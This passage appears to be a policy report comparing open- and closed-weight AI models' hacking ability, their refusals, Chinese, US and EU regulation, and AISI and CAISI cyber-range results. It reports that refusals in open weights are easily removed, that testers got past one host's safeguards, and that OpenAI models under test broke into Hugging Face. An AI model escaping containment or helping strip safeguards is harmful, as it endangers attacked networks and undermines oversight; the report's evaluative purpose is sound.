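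K3.1 Pro refused almost all of FAR.AI's direct requests but none of AISI's tasks, probably because the two groups asked in different ways. FAR.AI's requests were openly harmful, while AISI gave the model tools, a simulated company network and a goal, as a company might when it hires someone to test its defences. Moonshot seems to have trained the model to refuse openly harmful requests but carry out tasks that resemble security testing.

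The second kind matters more for cyberattacks, because an attacker can set a model to work on a network without describing the work as a crime. Opus 4.7's results show that a developer can make a model refuse such tasks, but then defenders lose its help too, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

### Removed, or never there?

Kratsios accused foreign companies of deliberately stripping out safeguards, while Anthropic said safeguards probably don't survive copying. A third possibility is that the developer never trained its model to refuse this kind of work. A tester could not tell these explanations apart, because the model would comply in all three cases.

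No public evidence shows that anyone removed refusals of hacking tasks from GLM-5.2 or the two Kimi models. K3.1 Pro complied with AISI's tasks as Moonshot released it, without modification. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot never taught it to decline such tasks, and the same is probably true of Z.ai and GLM-5.2.

Where refusals do exist, people who have the weights can often undo them with little effort, and attempts to make refusals last have mostly failed so far, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework, which Z.ai itself wrote with the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that one skilled team is enough, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else to download.

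If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse hacking tasks as firmly as Opus 4.7 does, a capable group with its own hardware would have lost a little time. The refusals would have been a bigger obstacle for people who use GLM-5.2 through someone else's service, because they can't alter the weights there and would have to find a bypass or another host. That is a real benefit, but the refusals would also have hindered Z.ai's customers who do defensive work.

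### Moonshot's data removal

Moonshot, which the US government accuses of copying Claude, tried a safeguard that works differently from refusals. Before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, it removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the main counterexample to the idea that Chinese developers publish models without restraint.

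Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

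The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. It still gained about 48 points over K3, instead of about 57, so roughly five-sixths of the improvement survived. That fraction may understate the loss, because scores have little room to rise near 100%. The cuts also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The British and American institutes compare models by their odds of solving a task, and on that scale the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the improvement. By any of these measures, the model Moonshot published is much better at exploiting flaws than the one it published in July.

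One reason may be that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training. If Moonshot didn't redo K3's original training, then K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking, and the cuts affected only what Moonshot would have added since. The encouraging research is about filtering the initial training data, which Tse and colleagues call one of the most durable defences available, because models that never saw the dangerous material are much harder to retrain for harm and do just as well on unrelated tasks.

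Hacking may also be hard to filter out of training data. Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, and that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Much of exploit writing is ordinary skill at reading code, running programs and fixing mistakes, all of which Moonshot deliberately kept.

Moonshot hasn't published the test behind these figures, so outsiders can't check how hard the tasks are, how much scores vary from run to run, or whether the two versions differed in other ways. They also can't test the uncut version, because Moonshot didn't release it. Moonshot had reasons to look responsible in October, when Washington was accusing it of copying and Beijing was proposing export controls on some AI hacking tools. But if it had invented the figures, it would probably have claimed a bigger cut.

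Moonshot reports that the cuts put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which the uncut version would have beaten. On this one test, then, Moonshot avoided publishing the strongest open model for exploiting flaws. But DeepSeek's result shows that one company holding back has a limited effect, because attackers can use whichever open model is best.

### Hosting companies as a point of control

Lambert's point that few people can run a leading model applies to Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Using only some of them at once saves computation, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory. Forkast puts the weights at 1.4 terabytes, which alone would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips.

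Well-funded organisations can run their own copies of the largest open models, as the security company Irregular did with K3 for its tests. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of people adapting these models for harm comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Everyone else must wait for smaller models that can do the same things, or rent access from a company that runs the large ones.

A hosting company can apply most of the deployment safeguards that a closed laboratory uses. It doesn't have to build its own filter, since the French company Mistral has published one, Shieldstral, that anyone can run alongside another model. A developer can also keep its model on controlled services before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing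 its safety evaluations.

The public tests give little evidence that hosts use these powers against hacking. FAR.AI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards on DeepSeek's own service, and AISI met no refusals when it tested K3.1 Pro through a hosted service. These were short tests by researchers, so they don't show whether a host would notice a customer attacking real companies for weeks and ban the account. A banned customer could move to another host, or load the weights onto rented bare machines, whose owner would see much less of what the model was doing.

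## Is it true that nobody abroad enforces guardrails?

Taken literally, Elbaz's claim was out of date when he made it. In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies brought in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which bind companies and carry penalties. Under Article 14, a provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep the records and report the case to the authorities. Hacking is a crime in China, so this duty applies when a customer uses a chatbot to break into a network. No American federal law puts the same duty on OpenAI or Anthropic.

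Article 2 limits the measures to services for the public inside China, so they don't cover a company that sells access only to foreigners or one that only publishes weights. They also don't require anyone to train a model to refuse hacking tasks, because the duty begins when the provider notices a crime.

The rules about opinion go further, since Article 17 requires any service that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. In practice, this covers nearly every public chatbot. Under the national standard for such services, GB/T 45654-2025, the developer must prepare a bank of questions that its model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The standard lists 31 risks, the first group of which covers incitement against the state and similar content, but the list doesn't include help with hacking.

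| Chinese rule | Binding on developers? | Who enforces it | Help with hacking | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes, for public services in China | CAC and other agencies | Only the duty to act on illegal use | Not covered |
| Standard for generative AI services (2025) | In practice, for services that must register | CAC and its provincial offices | Not a listed risk | Not covered |
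| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes, as network operators | CAC, police and other ministries | Bans supplying tools made specifically for intrusion | Not covered |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Nobody | Named as a risk | Named as a risk |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not yet passed | Undecided | Unknown | Unknown |

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its new AI provisions set tasks for the government without requiring developers to build any specific safeguard. According to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026), the new article on AI mostly promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power, and encourages people to use AI for defence. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* adds that the amendments strengthen ethical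 oversight and risk monitoring.

The amendments also raised fines for companies that neglect their own network security. The maximum for an ordinary operator after a large data leak rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000). The older ban on supplying tools "made specifically" for intrusion would be difficult to use against Moonshot or Z.ai, because a general model has thousands of legitimate uses.

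The law does apply to conduct abroad, but not in a way that serves Elbaz's purposes. The Library of Congress notes that the law now covers any overseas conduct that harms China's cybersecurity, whereas it used to cover only attacks on critical infrastructure. China can therefore use it to pursue foreigners who attack Chinese networks, but it doesn't protect a hospital in Ohio from someone using a Chinese model to attack it.

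### Warnings without duties

Chinese officials know about the problem. On 14 September the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a third version of its AI safety framework, prepared under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Like American critics, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can then repair every copy. It also states that AI greatly lowers the skill an attack requires, because an attacker can give instructions in ordinary language.

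The committee criticises closed models too. It writes that their makers design the safeguards alone, that outsiders can't easily audit them, and that the safeguards handle context poorly, as Hugging Face's staff found in July.

This is guidance, though. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a law firm's note, calls the 2024 version non-binding, and the 2026 version is the same kind of document. On open models, Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, spell out prohibited uses and tell downloaders what they are responsible for. All of that depends on downloaders choosing to comply. Still, the committee has moved beyond the standards plans of a year earlier, in which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about abuse of open-source models.

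Binding law has been slower. When the legislature added the AI article to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) described it as a move away from a single comprehensive AI law, which had stalled. Officials then revived the idea, and in March 2026 the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation. The planning agency's spokesperson repeated the promise on 31 July, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, and another official from the agency did so on 3 November.

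The November version was the most specific, with the official, Wang Ruomeng, speaking of a basic, comprehensive law and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that China still has no national law specifically on AI. The announcement did not mention hacking or open weights.

It is hard to guess what such a law would do about open models, because the government is proud of them. TMTPost reports that in the July statement, the spokesperson praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for publishing trillion-parameter models and boasted that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. Earlier that month, policy analysts had told Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, that regulation might soon change. The clearest sign of a change since then is a draft export catalogue, which would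 ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict those of tools for finding software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that the timing was awkward, because the proposal appeared just as Z.ai's latest model became available for anyone to download.

The strongest language came in November from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This warning is about AI acting on its own, which is a different problem from a criminal directing it. An essay in Qiushi can signal where policy is going, but it doesn't bind Moonshot.

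### What Chinese models do refuse

On political content, the rules show up in the models. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot had just published. The testers asked it politically sensitive questions and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers matched. (The score is a share of talking points, so 26% doesn't mean the model refused a quarter of the questions.)

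K2 Thinking scored about 26% for censorship in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the centre had tested. It scored 7% in English, and censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. This roughly fits a company that has to satisfy a Chinese regulator and has little reason to censor answers for anyone else.

In the same evaluation, K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications. Whatever Moonshot did to control the model's political answers didn't stop it from hacking in a test. This shows that a developer can train a model to follow political limits without training it to refuse attacks. It isn't evidence that Moonshot was laxer than the American companies, since GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 solved about two-thirds of the same tasks.

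Training a model to avoid political questions is also as easy to undo as any other training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions the original avoided. If the Chinese government can't keep its own political restrictions in a published model, it couldn't keep a rule against hacking in one either.

China's political controls show that the CAC can make companies train a behaviour into a model, test it against a numerical target and keep a service off the market until it passes. The CAC could presumably do the same for hacking tasks, at least for models that Chinese companies offer in China, but it has had other priorities.

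A September article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, in the CAC's journal gives some idea of those priorities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six major AI risks, the first of which was the threat to political and ideological security. On hacking, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what attackers could do, but he did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

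### What Chinese companies promise

Some Chinese developers have gone further than the law requires. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments in China. Moonshot also voluntarily cut hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro.

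The most detailed promise is the framework for open-weight models that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, but should restrict a yellow model's release or make it gradual. If a model crosses a red line, such as those for cyber offence, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

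They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It should be judged by what a well-funded group could get it to do by retraining it, since its behaviour can be changed after release. This standard is stricter than the one much of the industry uses.

The weakness is that the developer applies the standard to itself. If Z.ai puts a model in the wrong zone, nobody outside the company can stop the release. Even the staged release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders a head start of less than ten weeks. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), and anyone could download the weights by 22 October.

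### Holding America and Europe to the same test

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to make their models refuse help with hacking. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 refuses hacking tasks because Anthropic chose to train it that way, and the company could choose differently for its next model.

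Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. If a developer breaks its own plan, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable. In China, no equivalent official can take Z.ai to court for ignoring its three zones.

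The Californian law is still poorly suited to ordinary cybercrime. A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and it either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. An attack by a ransomware gang that uses a model as an assistant falls outside that definition. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither law stops a company from publishing weights.

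American open-weight releases therefore depend on the developer's judgement, much as Chinese ones do. Although no law required it, OpenAI deliberately trained its gpt-oss models for biological and hacking misuse before releasing them in August 2025, and compared the results with other open and closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend that everyone run this kind of worst-case test.

CAISI found that, a month after release, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from Hugging Face as Kimi K2 Thinking had at the same point. Gpt-oss also did better on Cybench, one of CAISI's two hacking tests, scoring 49.5% to Kimi's 40%. So at the end of 2025, someone who wanted to run an open model without supervision could find a capable American one.

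The European Union has the strictest binding rules of the three, and from Washington the EU is abroad too. Its AI Act generally gives open-source models lighter duties, but that relief ends for a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. Moonshot trained the smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 very probably crossed it.

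A developer above the threshold must test its model adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. This applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, including Moonshot. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists cyber offence as one of the risks to address. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese company, and Meta had refused to sign. Companies that don't sign the code still have these duties, because the duties come from the Act.

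Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too soon to tell whether the Commission will fine a laboratory in Beijing that gives its model away.

### Countries, or weights?

The difference in enforcement is between open and closed models, but it can look like a difference between countries because the strongest open models of late 2026 are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. A Chinese company that runs a closed service for Chinese customers is legally required to act against hackers it finds among them. If an American company publishes its model's weights, it can't do the same to hackers who run their own copies.

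Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models aren't inherently safer. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a fair example, since OpenAI's own models carried it out. But that was a failure to contain a model under test, so it is little evidence of whether a criminal finds it easier to misuse a closed service or a downloaded copy.

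In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, objects to the whole comparison. Xiao argues that talk of security has made a few American firms the gatekeepers of frontier AI and become a way to exclude rivals. The argument has some merit, given what Anthropic stands to gain, but it doesn't change how Chinese models behave when someone gives them hacking tasks.

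Nationality still matters for police access to logs and for testing. American police can demand logs from an American company, as Stamos pointed out, but logs at a Chinese host help them only if Chinese authorities cooperate. British and American institutes tested K3 after Moonshot had released it, so their findings could not change the released weights.

### Whom the rules reach

Rules for developers work until the model is released. After that, the risk depends on the people who downloaded it, most of whom have no regulator and no licence that could be revoked.

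Tse and colleagues explain that under European law, someone who substantially changes a model can become its legal "provider" and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's guideline threshold for a substantial change is a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way would normally stay below the threshold.

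Licence restrictions often disappear too when someone uploads an altered version of the original model. Tse and colleagues treat it as unsettled who is responsible after a harmful modification.

Attackers are subject to criminal law, and every country discussed here already bans hacking. Those bans can be enforced only if the suspect has been identified and is in a place that will arrest or extradite them. A gang that runs K3.1 Pro on its own machines in a third country breaks its victims' laws regardless of what Beijing requires of Moonshot.

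Elbaz was wrong that there is nobody on the other side. China has a regulator with real power over AI companies, and it uses that power to regulate speech. He was right on the narrower point that matters for attacks, which is that no Chinese authority is known to require developers to make their models refuse hacking tasks before publishing the weights. No American federal authority requires it either. If Beijing adopted such a rule, it could change the next Kimi or GLM model, but people who have already saved the weights of K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would still have them.

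## How good are open models at attacking networks, and how far behind are they?

By late 2026 the best open-weight models could take over a small simulated company network without human help. Closed models had reached the same level roughly four to seven months earlier, depending on the test and how the testers count. But by December, OpenAI's newest models could also take over a much better protected network, where the best open model tested failed every time.

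### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

Testers measure hacking ability in two main ways. The first is to set narrow tasks that each test one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the model has to exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, then produce the text to prove it succeeded. These tasks are easy to score, so testers can run hundreds of attempts per model.

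A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack. The British institute AISI built one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

Long attacks are hard because each step is another chance to fail. If a model has the same chance p of completing each step and can't retry, it finishes all 32 steps with probability p³², which is about 19% if p is 95% and about 72% if p is 99%. Real models can retry, so this only illustrates how a modest gain in reliability per step can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does.

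Claude Mythos Preview made a similar jump in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

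To say how far behind an open model is, testers look for a closed model that did about equally well and compare the dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

The calculated lag depends on which tasks, closed model and release date are used. An open model may match one closed model on narrow tasks but only an older one on a wider range of tasks. Several closed models may have similar scores, and using the earliest gives the longest lag. An open model's developer may also offer it through its own service weeks before publishing the weights.

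### AISI's July study

Open models were already improving quickly in 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that DeepSeek's R1 from January scored 26.7% on CVE-Bench, about half of what Moonshot's K2 Thinking scored in November. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking.

AISI published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 were for experts with more than ten.

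GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, although the top level had only eight tasks on which to compare models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

GLM-5.2 was further behind on The Last Ones. AISI usually ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not among the best closed models even when it was new. AISI combined the results for GLM-5.2 into its headline estimate of 4 to 7 months.

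AISI gives less weight to the result from the ranges because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. Losing track would matter less if an attacker was supervising the model and could redirect it.

The open models were also much cheaper to run:

| Cost of | Closed model | Open model |
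|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on a range | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | About $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One full-length run on a range | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One narrow task | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One narrow task | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other hosts, so its real costs may have differed. The narrow-task figures cover only tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, which are presumably the easier ones. DeepSeek's $1.19 attack was also weaker. Even so, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

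CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. In general ability, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so it was further behind in general ability than in hacking. One would expect the opposite if Z.ai had built it mainly by copying models that refuse to demonstrate attacks.

### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Each task gives the model a known flaw and awards partial credit for each stage it completes towards an exploit that would let an attacker take full control.

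Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was even larger at the final stage, where an exploit can run any code the attacker chooses. K3 reached that stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it on 20 on average. K3 earned all its points for partial progress, and someone would have to complete its exploits before an attacker could use them.

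K3 did better on The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first finished it. The best closed models finished in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

K3's average of 17 is close to the 16 that AISI had measured for Opus 4.6 with the same token limit. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so K3 was about five months behind on this range. This is consistent with the institutes' finding that K3 was "significantly below" the frontier, because the best models had improved a lot in those five months.

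CAISI also combines results from different tests into a single score. Every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half the tasks in a set (odds of 1 to 1) would solve about 91% of them (10 to 1) with 400 more points. K3's score is uncertain because CAISI had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates models' hacking ability with a combined score, the Cyber ECI. In October, its researchers Lee and Barry (2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) concluded that open models were 6 to 7 months behind. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores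 come from only a few tests.

Epoch estimates a longer lag for open models than AISI does, but much of the difference comes from how they measure it. Epoch counted back from October, when it did the analysis, while AISI counts back from the open model's release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so by AISI's method it was only four to five months behind the same two models. AISI's method measures how long a given ability takes to reach open models, and Epoch's measures how old the best openly available ability is on a particular day.

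A third group reached a similar figure by estimating how long each task would take a human. Its study, described in a copy of Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* on 4o4-ai, combined seven existing tests with 291 new tasks. Ten professional hackers helped calibrate the time estimates. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. The researchers put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind.

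Open models may lag somewhat further behind in hacking than they do in general. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the general lag at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated a general lag of 93 days for K3.1 Pro. However, CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 suggests the opposite, and these groups used different tests and ways of counting.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

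In its newest comparison, published on 8 December, AISI concluded that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 performed comparably on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. AISI chose Mythos 5 to represent the closed frontier of June 2026, and Anthropic had stronger models by December.

Faisal gives the detailed results. Both models used the same software and security tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and left K3.1 Pro unchanged.

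The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network that follows basic security advice. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the network checks that its traffic is genuine. The model starts inside the network and has 23 steps to complete. K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average. Mythos 5 finished 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average.

Doing Life Advanced is harder because the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can reach only one website, which AISI made vulnerable on purpose. The machines behind it have their security updates installed, and user accounts have fewer privileges. K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, but its best attempt reached step 21 of 23. The two models performed similarly on average.

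Each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts succeeded, and about $420 on the advanced version, where one in ten did. Failed runs could cost more, because a model that never finishes may use up its whole allowance of 200 million tokens, but the total would still be trivial for a ransomware gang.

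Anthropic released Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, according to Epoch AI. The date was almost certainly 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October.

24 October − 9 June = 137 days ≈ 4.5 months

Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November, 145 to 174 days (about 4.8 to 5.7 months) after 9 June, depending on the day of release. This lag is more relevant for an attacker who wants to run the model privately. The shorter lag given earlier applies to anyone willing to use Moonshot's service, since K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks there.

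Both figures hold only if no earlier closed model was as good as Mythos 5. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. If Mythos Preview could have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag to K3.1 Pro's first release would be 200 days, or about 6.6 months, counted from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

The estimates are closer together than the headlines suggest if they are all counted from the open model's first release:

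| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | CAISI, combined hacking tests | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (February) | 5 months |
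| GLM-5.3 (August) | Lee and Barry, Cyber ECI | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (March to April) | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | AISI, new ranges | Mythos 5 (June) | 4.5 months |

AISI says the time gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" since July. Open models are still much more capable than they were, because K3.1 Pro is the first to catch up with the jump that closed models made in the spring.

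### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten don't mean that K3.1 Pro would succeed 30% of the time if AISI kept testing it. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The standard method for small samples leaves out any rate that would produce a result at least that extreme, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. For zero successes in 12 attempts, the upper limit p is the rate at which 12 failures in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

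(1 − p)¹² = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.26

The same method gives these intervals:

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro on Doing Life: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos 5 on Doing Life: 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 on the hardest range: 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 26% |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely, so the results don't show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. The two models had five successes between them, split three to two, which is as even as a split of five can be.

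The results also don't show that the two models are equally good. Mythos 5 succeeded twice, so K3.1 Pro would have needed at least eight successes in ten for the difference to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Even if one model were twice as reliable as the other, ten attempts each would usually be too few to detect it. The average number of steps is better evidence that the models are similar, because it also uses information from the failed attempts. AISI's word "comparable" is fair, but AISI also writes in its summary that K3.1 Pro "matches" Mythos 5, which ten attempts can't establish.

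### What open models haven't done

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route, and security reviewers checked its design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find its own way into a network built to keep attackers out.

K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 each failed all 12 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated fault stopped its last one (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

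Twelve attempts per model are enough to show a difference this large. If K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally good and faced the same conditions, the chance that all 12 successes in their 24 runs would go to GPT-6.2 Astra is about one in 2.7 million. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which makes its result somewhat less impressive, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt in the same trial. AISI had also switched off the safeguards on all three OpenAI models, so the public wouldn't get the same help from them.

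Twelve failures are weak evidence that K3.1 Pro can never succeed. A model that succeeds in one of every ten attempts on average would fail 12 times in a row 28% of the time. An attacker with a cheap model can also keep trying, though on a real network each failure might alert someone.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the usual lag of four to seven months holds, an open model of similar ability will appear between January and April 2027. AISI expects one during 2027, according to Faisal. The January-to-April estimate extrapolates from a few models, and AISI warned in July that the past lag didn't show whether open developers could repeat the latest jumps.

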